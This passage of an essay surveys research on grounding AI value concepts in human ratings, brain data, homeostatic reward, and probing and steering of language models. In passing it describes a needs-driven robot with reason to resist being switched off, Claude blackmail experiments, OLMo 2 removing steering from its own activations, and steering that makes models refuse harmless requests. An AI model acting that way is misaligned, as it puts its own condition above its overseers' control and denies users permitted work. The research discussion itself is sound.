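Researchers can adjust a model's weights until it predicts the human data better, rather than reading ratings from a fixed model. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) did this with people's sensory and motor ratings. The tuned models matched people substantially better on most dimensions, though taste and smell improved little, apparently because most words get similar ratings on them. Training in a question-and-answer format did not reorganise the models' representations in the same way. A model can evidently be trained to answer questions about experience without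 its representations changing much, which fits the earlier finding that models rate emotion well but leave it out of their lists.

Similarity judgments may teach a model things that raters were never asked to score. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) tuned video models on people's judgments of which social scenes were alike. Linear probes could then read valence, arousal and dominance from the models, although the models had not been explicitly trained to represent them. The tuned models also explained some human judgments that a language model reading captions could not, which suggests that people notice things in a social scene that a caption leaves out.

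Using brain recordings is the most direct attempt to capture experience without relying on words. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A person listens to audio in a scanner, and the model processes the same audio. An added layer turns the model's averaged output into a prediction of activity at each point in the brain. Training adjusts the added layer and most of the model to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual activity.

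Tuning models on brain data has had some success with social understanding. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) tuned an audio and video model on responses to the sitcom *Friends* in a brain region that processes social interaction. The model improved on a related social task.

The same approach failed with moral judgment. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used brain scans of people who read about harmful, impure and neutral acts and rated how wrong the acts were. They tuned small language models on the scans, on ETHICS, a set of everyday moral judgments, or on both. They measured how well the models' activations predicted brain activity in scans held back from training. For one model, the correlation was 0.217 before any tuning and 0.213 after tuning on both. For the largest model, it rose from 0.271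 to 0.273, or fell to 0.237 when the model was tuned on the scans first. Adding scans didn't reliably improve accuracy on ETHICS either.

The models predicted activity in moral regions no better than in the visual regions that Karpov and colleagues included as a control, so they may have had little specifically moral information to learn from. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 864 million parameters, and Karpov and colleagues think larger sets of scans are necessary. Their result counts against this attempt more than against the idea.

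Even with better data, brain recordings might not add much about valence, the simplest emotional dimension. Radwan and Liu (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, compared a valence direction from language models with the electrical brain activity of 123 people watching emotional videos. A simple projection of the brain signals tracked the videos' positions along the model's direction. Thirty-six programs trained to recognise emotions from brain signals had already learned the same direction, and training them on the language model's version didn't help. Combining programs that differed in other respects did improve results. Radwan and Liu used a language model to interpret brain activity, but their finding may also apply in reverse. If a model has already learned valence from text, tuning it on brain signals would be useful mainly for whatever else the signals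 contain.

Matching brain activity is also a different goal from matching what people say they feel. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) found that a map of emotions from a model trained on images as well as text matched viewers' brain activity better than maps based on people's own reports. Researchers can collect far more similarity judgments from a model than from people, which may partly explain the result. A closer match with the brain isn't necessarily a better guide to values. For example, a scan of someone enjoying a humiliating prank accurately records the enjoyment, so a model tuned on it would learn that such pranks are fun.

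### Whose experience the data describe

Most of these methods average ratings across people. If half the raters give "obedience" a pleasantness of 1 and the other half give it 5, the average is 3, and a model trained on the average learns a middling rating that nobody gave. The problem gets worse if one group supplies most of the ratings, because that group's view can then be mistaken for the view of people in general.

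Regression can preserve such differences by giving each rater a personal adjustment to the shared weights, but this requires many more ratings from each person. There is already a separate brain-tuned speech model for each participant, though for the technical reason that people's scans contain different numbers of usable points.

Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging altogether. They argue that people often seem to disagree because they live in different circumstances, and that people's values improve as they learn, so an average would discard both the circumstances and the learning. The moral graph therefore stores the situation with each comparison. It still promotes some cards over others. All its participants were American, and the researchers say it is unclear how well the process would work in places with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

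Experiential ratings seem to carry over between some languages. Models tuned on Dutch sensory and motor ratings got better at predicting English ones, and vice versa. This is a fairly easy test, though, because Dutch and English speakers have a lot in common. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) ran a harder test, using maps fitted to English ratings of valence and arousal to predict Chinese ratings, and vice versa. Because the two sets of ratings used different scales, it first rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. This makes them comparable, but it would hide a real difference if speakers of one language generally had milder reactions.

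Averaging people's ratings is probably safer for some components than for others. Two people may agree about how hungry someone gets during a religious fast but disagree about whether the fast is devotion or pointless suffering. A model could learn the level of hunger from everyone's combined ratings, but it should represent their judgments of the fast separately.

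## Building value concepts from a system's own needs and rewards

A model tuned on people's ratings can predict how hungry someone gets during a religious fast, but it doesn't get hungry. Some researchers want to give artificial systems needs, so that things can go well or badly for them, and let value concepts form around those needs. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots with soft, vulnerable bodies that they would have to look after. A robot that can break would benefit from telling harmful things from harmless ones, and it might extend that distinction to what affects the people around it. Man and Damasio later worked with Hartmut Neven to test whether vulnerability helps a network cope when concepts change.

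### Reward as a falling need

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer normally decides what earns reward, such as scoring points in a game. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead derived the reward from the state of a body. They wanted to explain animal behavior, but the same mathematics works for a machine.

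Their agent has internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, and each has an ideal value, its set point. The drive, D, measures how far the variables are from their set points:

D = (gap₁ⁿ + gap₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where each gap is a distance from a set point, and n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose an animal needs only food and water, n is 4 and m is 2. If it is three units short of food and not thirsty, its drive is √(3⁴) = 9. A one-unit meal reduces the gap to 2 and the drive to √(2⁴) = 4, so the reward is 5. The same meal brings different rewards in other conditions:

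| Food gap | Water gap | Drive before meal | Drive after meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

In the model, food is worth more to a hungrier animal and less to one that is also thirsty, and it punishes one that is already full. Real animals behave much the same way. Rats, for example, work harder for food after going without it. The simulated animal also avoids gambles. If it is three units short of food, a two-unit meal brings a reward of 8 and a one-unit meal brings 5. An even chance of two units or nothing is therefore worth 4 on average, less than a certain one-unit meal.

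Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as it can to the set points, provided it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the body's starting and ending states. An animal with a food gap of 3 could let it grow to 4 and then eat until full, for rewards of −7 and 16. The total is 9, the same as for eating at once. If the animal counts rewards one step later at 90%, the total for waiting falls to −7 + 14.4 = 7.4, so it eats at once.

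Things that don't affect the body can also acquire value by predicting something that does. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, animals received a signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared because the animals learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents learned the same response. A concept of danger could plausibly begin like this, though it would cover only dangers to the agent's own body.

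### Sharing another agent's need

An agent that only regulates its own body has no reason to feed another agent. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) looked for the smallest change that would give it a reason. They based their first simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a partner who has no other source of food. Both agents run low on energy at random moments, and the episode ends if either stays low for ten steps.

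Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food. In two of them, they added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner).

| Version | Sees the partner's energy | Shares the partner's drive | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, hungry partner or not |
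| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner was low |

In a second simulation, the agent had to carry food along a corridor to a trapped partner. In a third, both agents moved around a field, and either could become too weak to move until the other brought food. Again, agents helped only when they shared drives.

How much the agent helps depends on the weight of 0.5 given to its partner's drive. In the corridor, the drive is the square of the energy gap, and a meal reduces the gap by 0.1. If the agent is 0.2 short and its partner is 0.4 short, eating lowers the agent's drive by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Passing the food lowers it by half of 0.16 − 0.09, which is 0.035, so sharing is slightly better. If both are 0.2 short, eating still lowers the drive by 0.03, but sharing lowers it by only 0.015. Leaving aside walking time, the partner has to be nearly twice as hungry as the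 agent before it gets the meal.

In these experiments the simulation gave the agent its partner's energy level. Real animals have to infer such states from faces and behaviour, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that a fixed formula computed from its energy. The agent learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied this to its partner's expression. In the corridor, pairs with a shared drive survived for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 when the agent could read its partner's expression but didn't share its drive. Pairs with a shared drive still lasted 1,100 to 1,600 steps when the agent had never learned to read expressions, and Yoshida and Man don't have a full explanation for this.

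Cognitive empathy's failure isn't very surprising, because the agent had information about its partner's energy but was not rewarded for keeping that energy up. Yoshida and Man added the shared drive themselves and chose its weight, so it didn't develop out of the agent's own needs. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn to help once a designer gives it a drive tied to its partner's state, but they leave open whether an agent with needs of its own would develop such a drive by itself.

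### Borrowing a driver's pulse

A designer can also take the bodily signal from people instead of giving the machine needs of its own. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, had four people each drive a simulated car around a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. When someone is frightened or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse at the fingertip shrinks. In one recording, the driver's pulse shrank before the car hit a wall.

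McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the pulse from the driver's view. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error on new footage was between 0.10 and 0.19, much better than guessing. It predicted the most stress near walls and in tight turns. They then trained a driving agent on a mixture of two rewards:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size.

As an invented example, suppose a fast route scores 0.8 for the task and 0.3 for pulse size, while a slower one scores 0.6 and 0.7. If λ is 1, the agent takes the fast route. If λ is 0.5, the routes score 0.55 and 0.65, so it takes the slower one.

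The agents' three tasks were driving fast, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. On each, agents trained with a balanced mixture of the two rewards learned faster than agents trained with either alone, and the pulse reward also reduced collisions during training. A likely reason is that the predicted pulse provides feedback at every moment before a crash, while the crash itself provides it only once.

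The pulse captures a reaction that drivers might never put into words, which is an advantage over ratings. But the agent can't learn from it what the person was afraid of, or whether the fear was reasonable. Someone about to admit a mistake to their boss may be as tense as someone about to hit a wall, so an assistant that learned to avoid human stress in general could discourage people from admitting mistakes.

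### Where human values might come from

Designs like these assume that human values grow out of bodily needs and feelings, but it is unclear how far this is true of a value like fairness. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks such values come mostly from language. On this account, the cortex learns concepts by prediction, much as a language model does, and culture largely shapes how those concepts are associated. Separate reward systems in the brain then make some concepts attractive or unpleasant, and people also pick up values by copying behaviour that others approve of.

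Food, shelter and physical safety produce strong rewards, but people in rich countries usually have all three. Millidge argues that this leaves them largely free to pursue goals that come from language. This would explain why a book or a conversation can change someone's values without any change in their bodily needs, and why many comfortable people don't know what they want. Millidge calls the account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. If it is broadly right, a language model already has most of the structure of human values and mainly lacks the connection to reward, and giving it something like hunger would teach it little about fairness.

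Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives inborn reactions a larger role. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the learning subsystem to a neural network that starts out random and learns from experience. Genes specify how the steering subsystem works. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes places social instincts in the steering subsystem. These inborn reactions lie behind compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice.

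Suppose evolution has given people an unpleasant reaction to a friend's humiliation. The problem is how this inborn reaction gets connected to a concept that didn't exist at birth. Pain from a hot stove reaches the brainstem along nerves that exist from birth, but no nerve carries the information that a friend has been humiliated. That information exists only in the learning subsystem, which each person builds up from experience, and nothing there is labelled "friend" or "humiliation" in a form that genes could refer to. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, although Harnad's symbol grounding problem was about how words get connected to the world.

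Value concepts could start from simple cues. A baby's face might trigger an inborn reaction in a parent, whose brain could then learn to predict that reaction from the thought of the child. But children stop looking like babies, and the parent's own concepts change too, so the connection between the thought and the reaction has to keep adjusting. A fast-learning AI system would have the same problem, perhaps more severely.

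In a talk for the Foresight Institute, *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes asked what kind of reward function could lead to a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness. Byrnes had no good answer yet but expected the true one to be far more convoluted than anything in the literature. Yoshida and Man's simulations avoid most of this difficulty because the partner has only one need and the agent receives a number that represents it. Even the version with expressions works only because both agents produce them in the same way, so a robot that had learned what its own low battery looked like would get little help from this in recognising a lonely person.

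Language models may make the problem easier in one respect. A developer can use labelled text to find the direction in a model's activations that represents humiliation, which evolution could not do, and could then try to connect a reward to it.

### Reward in a maze of emoji

Rewards may already connect to concepts in language models without anyone designing the connection. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several language models to move around a maze of emoji. The ruler emoji brought a reward, the card index brought a punishment and the receipt brought neither. The researchers chose emoji without strong emotional associations, and the main results held when they swapped the rewarded and punished ones.

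After training, Han and colleagues computed one direction from the model's activations for moves that led to reward and another for moves that led to punishment. These directions were almost exactly opposite. Pleasant emotion concepts lay towards the reward end and unpleasant ones towards the punishment end, although the maze contained nothing emotional. Directions computed the same way before training showed little of this pattern.

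Steering with the punishment direction made the models describe themselves more negatively, doubt their answers, refuse harmless requests and keep going back over their reasoning. It had these effects even in models that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that the models already had this direction and that training made use of it. They call it a functional welfare axis, which represents how well things are going for the system relative to its goals. They don't claim that the system feels anything.

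This fits Millidge's account rather well, because the models had already learned concepts of good and bad from text, and the reward attached new things to those concepts. But reward may not be essential, since the effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Han also suspects that the models don't come to like the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though the team hasn't studied this rigorously.

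The "good" end of this axis may have little to do with moral goodness. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a similar direction in a small Qwen model by having it process games in which a player works out a hidden rule from feedback. They interpret it as the model's estimate of whether it is on the right track. Pushing the model towards the high end made it stick to its current approach to a maths problem, and pushing it the other way made it backtrack. When they trained models to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", using that word in variable names made the models explain their code less, as if they were more confident.

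Han and colleagues found that their axis distinguishes right answers from wrong ones even among answers given with similar confidence, so it seems to track more than confidence. But a con artist's plan is also going well when a pensioner hands over her savings. If developers rewarded a model for such sales, the model might come to represent them as going well, and nothing about the axis would make the model take the pensioner's loss into account.

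In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether a model acts on its internal good and bad states. A model "visited" two meaningless places, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and described each one several times. Berg and Kaiser then had it reprocess the same text while they added a pleasant or unpleasant direction to its activations for one of the zones. They turned off this steering and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. Five of the seven models clearly favoured zones paired with the pleasant direction and avoided zones paired with the unpleasant one, and the preference grew with the strength of the steering.

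The study also examined one of these models, OLMo 2, at four stages of training. The valence direction was present after pretraining and barely changed afterwards, but it had almost no influence on the model's choices until later training, mainly preference optimisation. The model seems to have learned the representation from text and then come to use it in its choices through preference training.

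However, the models don't seem to treat the state as particularly their own. When the text described visits by someone called Maya, steering had about the same effect on the models' choices. The models also predicted that Sam, who had never been to either zone, would prefer the one with the pleasant direction. They apparently learned that the place was good, rather than that they had felt good there. This differs from a need in Keramati and Gutkin's sense, in which a state is bad for the particular body in it.

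### The risks of giving a machine needs

A robot that gets its reward from a full battery has a reason to stop people from switching it off or sending it out in the rain, and to put its own needs before theirs. If a care robot gave its patient's needs a weight of 0.5 relative to its own, as in Yoshida and Man's experiments, it would recharge before dealing with an equally urgent need of the patient. The developer could raise the weight to 100, but then the robot's own needs would hardly affect its behavior, and the developer might as well reward it directly for the patient's welfare.

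A machine's needs may also give it the wrong concepts. Boiling water doesn't damage a robot's metal hand, and a robot that can run alone for a year doesn't need company. If such a robot built its concept of harm around its own body, the concept would include dust and low voltage but might leave out scalds and loneliness. Developers could give machines needs closer to human ones, but they would have to know which needs matter for which values, and Byrnes doesn't think anyone knows this yet.

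Even a well-chosen need depends on a signal that can be wrong. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, animals estimate what food will do for them from its taste, which is why they like saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. An agent that gets its reward from its partner's expression has a similar weakness, because making the partner look well fed would lower the agent's drive as effectively as feeding the partner.

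Distress may also make a system behave worse. The post *Desiderata for Functional Welfare Experiments on LLMs* (2026) warns that models with persistently negative internal states may be more prone to misaligned behaviour. Its evidence includes the blackmail experiments with Claude. A robot that was always short of something it needed might somewhat resemble the desperate version of Claude.

The moral objection is that a system with real stakes might be able to suffer. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because developers could copy a suffering system many times. People who think grounding requires feeling should take this objection especially seriously, since on their view the method works only if the system can feel. Those who think the structure of experience is enough have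 less reason to take the risk, because a system might learn that structure from human data.

Current models already behave in some of the ways one would expect of a system that cares about its own condition. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that models try to end bad experiences when they get the chance. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo 2 a tool that could remove whatever they had added to its activations, but didn't tell it what they had added. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and 7% under steering in random directions. In one conversation, it said that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, and removed the negative steering in the same turn. Berg and Kaiser say their results leave open whether the model feels anything.

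*Desiderata for Functional Welfare Experiments on LLMs* points out a problem with making the bad states milder as a precaution. The axis that Han and colleagues found also tracks whether the model is succeeding. If a developer trained the model's internal state during failure to resemble its state during success, the model might stop detecting its own failures.

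## Testing whether a model's value concept is grounded

A developer could build a concept of cruelty from text, from people's ratings or from a robot's own needs, but someone would still have to check that the concept picks out cruelty. Cojocariu thinks no test in language can settle whether a concept is grounded, though that depends on what "grounded" means. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) treats grounding as a practical question, like how far to trust what another person says. On this view, a symbol is grounded to the degree that its use tracks the thing it stands for across many environments.

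Armstrong uses the example of judging how many people are in a room. Someone inside usually gets the number right, while someone outside may not. Even the person inside could be wrong if the light was poor and one of the "people" was a convincing robot. Armstrong therefore asks what a symbol is grounded as, and in which contexts. For example, a model's concept of "cruel" might track cruelty in news reports but only rudeness in chat messages.

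Armstrong defines perfect grounding from the point of view of an observer. An agent's symbol is perfectly grounded if, whatever the observer has seen,

P(the agent's symbol equals n) = P(the observer's own feature equals n)

for every n, where both probabilities are the observer's. An observer who is 80% sure that the room contains four people would also have to be 80% sure that the agent's count is four. Armstrong considers this far too strict for practical use, because the observer could never expect the agent to be wrong. It also shows that the test depends on the observer. Anyone can check a headcount by walking into the room, but the only check on a judgement of cruelty is somebody else's judgement. A test can show that a model agrees with careful people, but not that those people are right.

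To show even this much, a test has to separate cruelty from the things that usually accompany it. Suppose a test contains 50 cruel stories and 50 harmless ones, and a detector responds only to violent words. If 45 of the cruel stories and 5 of the harmless ones contain violent words, the detector gets 90% right. On a second test, where half the stories of each kind contain violent words, it gets 50%, the same as guessing. The second test would need cruel stories without violent words, such as one about someone who ruins a person's career for fun with a polite email, and harmless stories with them, such as one about a surgeon sawing through a leg.

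The test should also vary things such as how well the text is written, who does what to whom, and whether the model reads a definition, reads a story or makes a decision. Armstrong also suggested keeping the answer out of the training text, by giving GPT-3 every physics paper up to 1904 and seeing whether it could come up with relativity. An equivalent test for cruelty might use a way of tormenting people that nobody has written about yet.

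### From definitions to stories and decisions

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested whether a representation that they found using abstract descriptions of a value also works for stories and decisions. They studied six open models with three to nine billion parameters, and ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each value, they did the following:

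1. GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about the value and 400 unrelated ones. One sentence about patriotism described how it can unite diverse populations, while an unrelated one described children playing by a pond.
2. A language model explained each sentence in up to 80 words. (The main text of the paper names GPT-4o here, but the appendix says that each tested model wrote its own explanations.)
3. GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how much it had to do with the value.
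4. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict these scores from the model's activations, using 90% of the explanations. They kept the probe from the layer that worked best.
5. They applied the probe to the remaining explanations, to stories, and to the model's own reasoning about decisions.

In all six models and for all three kinds of text, the probe for the matching value scored higher than the probes for other values. So a curiosity probe trained only on abstract explanations could pick out stories about curiosity. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the stories for each value, and the probes' scores agreed well with their ratings.

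The sizes of the effects are hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues present them almost entirely in plots. Their summary measure is the gap between the matching score and the highest mismatched score, divided by the matching score. If the courage probe scored 4 and the highest mismatched score was 3, the measure would be 25%. It was significantly above zero for every model, which rules out a probe that only detects talk about values in general.

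But the test texts were more like the training texts than they seem. Some of the stories contain the name of the value. In one published example, a scientist persists out of ego and "not by courage", and in another a power grid is not "at rest". To get the reasoning about decisions, Zhang and colleagues asked each model to analyse a text "only from the perspective of human-value". A model will probably answer by discussing values in the abstract, which is what the probes were trained on.

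Zhang and colleagues then used the probes' directions to steer the models. While a model read a story, they added or subtracted the direction for a value, then asked whether the story was related to that value. They also asked the model to choose between two options, one of which expressed the value. Adding the direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" or choose the option that expressed the value, and subtracting it made the model less likely to do so. In one story, a baker always gives soldiers an extra bun because his son is serving. Qwen3-8B normally said that the story had nothing to do with patriotism, but with enough steering it said that the two were related.

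When Zhang and colleagues used abstract texts, the average probability of "yes" stayed at about 50% however strongly they steered the model. They suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors that steering can't easily move, while the applications of those values to particular cases are more flexible. They also say that abstract texts may lie in a region of the model's activations where steering has hardly any effect.

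A more mundane explanation is that the abstract texts were too easy, so the model was already nearly certain of its answers. Suppose steering always adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of any other answer. If the probability of "yes" for a story starts at 50%, it rises to 88%. If half of the abstract texts start at 99.9% and the other half at 0.1%, they move to 99.99% and 0.7%, so their average rises only from 50% to 50.4%. Steering would then seem to work much better on stories, even though it changed the log-odds equally for both kinds of text.

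Zhang and colleagues removed stories and decisions on which the model was already nearly certain, but kept such cases among the abstract texts, where it was nearly always certain. They note that steering mainly moves intermediate cases. A fairer comparison would use borderline abstract texts, such as a remark that keeping a promise can take some nerve, which may or may not be about courage. Until someone makes that comparison, there is little reason to think that abstract values are especially stable.

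A text can also be related to a value without describing anyone who shows it. When steering made Qwen call the scientist's story related to courage, its explanation was that the text contrasts courage with ego, so it still distinguished the scientist's behavior from courage. A similar probe for cruelty might respond as strongly to a leaflet about preventing cruelty as to a story about someone being cruel.

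Another problem is that the experiment measures decisions by the probability of each option's letter. In one example, a diner who is already full can accept a free dessert (A) or decline it (B). Llama 3 8B, without any steering, answered "A" and then wrote out the text of option B. If this is common, a change in the letters' probabilities may not mean a change in what the model prefers.

Finally, GPT-4o wrote most of the texts and supplied all the training scores, and the outside raters were language models too. The study shows that six models represent these values in a way that fits how GPT-4o uses the words. The models may agree because they learned from similar text, and people might not agree with any of them. The stories are text, so in Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms the study tests relational grounding, the connection of words to other words.

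### Three kinds of good

People call deeds, sentences and watches good, but they don't expect these kinds of goodness to go together. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models distinguish them, using 68 sentences that varied independently in morality and grammar. For example, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" also appeared as "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". On a scale from −10 to 10, people rated the two versions 8.9 and −7.0 for grammar, but gave them about the same high score for morality. A well-written sentence about selling fake cancer drugs got 8.2 for grammar and −8.1 for morality.

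Across all the sentences, people's average ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.05, so the two were almost unrelated. Some models' ratings were quite strongly related:

| | Own morality ratings with own grammar ratings | Own grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Own grammar ratings with people's morality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
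| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The first correlation did not differ significantly from people's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.07) or the last three models in the table, so learning from text doesn't inevitably cause the confusion.

The confusion also went in one direction, from morality to grammar. Qwen gave a grammar score of −3.8 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.3 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. But bad grammar hardly affected any model's moral ratings, which correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98. By Armstrong's standard, this is a good result for the moral concept, which kept tracking people's judgements while the grammar changed. But the test was fairly easy, since few people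 would hesitate when judging kidney donation or fake cancer drugs.

A second set of 68 sentences put objects with different prices into moral and immoral scenes, such as a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on the wrist of a nurse. When Qwen rated the objects alone, its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with their real prices. When it rated them within the sentences, the correlation with price fell to 0.24, while the correlation with morality was 0.73. Cho and colleagues compared these ratings with shop prices and didn't ask people to rate the same sentences, so people might also undervalue a clock on a fraudster's shelf. Morality can't fully explain the poor ratings, because GPT-4o mini's price ratings were unrelated to morality and still had a correlation of only 0.48 with real prices.

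To find the source of the confusion, Cho and colleagues examined the activations of three open models. They calculated a direction for each kind of good by subtracting average activations over 48 contrasting pairs, such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday". They then removed or reversed the moral direction. In the toy case from the first section, removing the direction changes the cruel sentence's activation from (3, 1, 4) to (0, 1, 0). Reversing it, by subtracting twice as much, gives (−3, 1, −4), which is as long as the original but points to the opposite end of the moral scale.

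When Cho and colleagues removed the moral direction from Qwen's middle layers, the correlation between its ratings and people's on a separate set of 464 moral scenarios fell from 0.92 to 0.68. This confirms that the model uses the direction for moral judgement. Removing or reversing the direction in the same layers made the model's grammar ratings more like people's. Reversing the direction at the best layer for prices raised the correlation with real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. The researchers used ratings of animals' sizes as a control to check that the intervention didn't change ratings of everything.

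So moral information was interfering with the other judgements. But the method is a rather drastic repair, because it makes the model worse at moral judgement while it is in use. A developer could apply it only when asking about grammar, but an assistant editing a cruel letter should be able to notice the cruelty while correcting the grammar.

The entanglement was already present in models that had only been pretrained. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes partly from the word "good" itself, which people use for every kind of value. Later training may add to it, since people who prefer one answer to another usually don't record whether it was kinder or just better written. The entanglement also doesn't always show in a model's behaviour. Mistral's grammar ratings were about as independent of morality as people's, but a sentence's position along the grammar direction in the model's activations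 still shifted with the sentence's moral content.

### Central and borderline cases

People consider some members of a category better examples than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and torturing a cat is a more typical case of cruelty than teasing a learner driver. According to prototype theory, people organise concepts around central cases and judge new cases by how typical they are. A model with a human-like concept of cruelty should therefore distinguish cruelty from kindness and also place torturing a cat nearer the centre of the category than teasing a learner driver.

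Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, found that the internal representations of 23 current models often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to preserve differences in typicality within one category. The problem persisted in larger models and at later stages of training.

This seems to contradict the earlier studies of moral foundations. Yu and colleagues found that models' internal moral distinctions line up with people's moral perceptions, and Reblitz-Richardson found a distinct direction for each of six foundations. But a model can have a reliable direction for a distinction that plays only a small part in how it arranges texts overall. Suppose a model represents three stories with three numbers each:

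- a kind nurse: (3, 0, 1)
- a cruel nurse: (3, 0, −1)
- a cruel sailor: (0, 3, −1)

A probe that reads the third number separates kind from cruel perfectly. But the two nurses have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while the two cruel characters have one of only 0.1, so overall the characters are grouped by occupation. Something like this probably explains most of the disagreement. It would also fit Reblitz-Richardson's finding that groups formed without labels barely matched the foundations.

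Li and colleagues then used 251,334 human moral annotations to train models in two ways. Standard training on responses taught the models to give the intended judgements, but left their internal categories largely unchanged and made them more vulnerable to disguised harmful requests. The other method, representational similarity optimization, adjusted the models' internal similarities to match people's categories, without using the responses. It improved explicit judgements less but made the models consistently less vulnerable to disguised harmful requests.

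The first result is a reason to be cautious about testing value concepts with questionnaires, because a model can learn to answer "yes, that's cruel" correctly without much change in how it represents cruelty. The second is some evidence that the arrangement affects behaviour, which comparing similarities can't show alone. Neither result shows that the arrangement has to come from experience, since the training used people's recorded judgements and the model felt nothing.

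Six months earlier, three of the same researchers had reported a related problem in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026). They argued that models compress distinct moral concepts until the concepts are nearly uniform. Rebuilding the moral features with sparse autoencoders improved the models' moral reasoning.

### Who did what to whom

If Anna trips Tom and laughs while he cries, Anna is being cruel. If they swap roles, Tom is the cruel one. Both stories contain the same people, actions and feelings, so a system that represents only which concepts are present can't identify who is being cruel. It also has to connect each person to a role, a process researchers call role-filler binding.

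In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information is present in the part of a model's activity that is easiest for researchers to read. Wes Gurnee and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that a small part of a model's activations works as a "workspace". For each token, they found the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token. Researchers can read the most active directions at any moment as a list of words. The workspace accounts for only 6–7% of the variation in activations, but swapping concepts in it changes what the model does. Monitors could use it to detect that a model is planning to deceive someone before the model writes anything.

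The test used 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. The sentences varied in who acted, who was mentioned first, and how the sentence was built. When asked who treated someone, one model gave "doctor" a probability of 99% after "The doctor treated the lawyer", 8% after "The lawyer treated the doctor", and 27% after "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". So the model can keep track of the roles and isn't just naming whoever comes first.

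Dawlah and colleagues then trained probes to recover the roles from different parts of the activations at the end of each sentence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Part of the activations | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Everything except the workspace | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| A random part with as many dimensions as the workspace | 64% | 59% | 59% |
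| The workspace | 59% | 57% | 57% |

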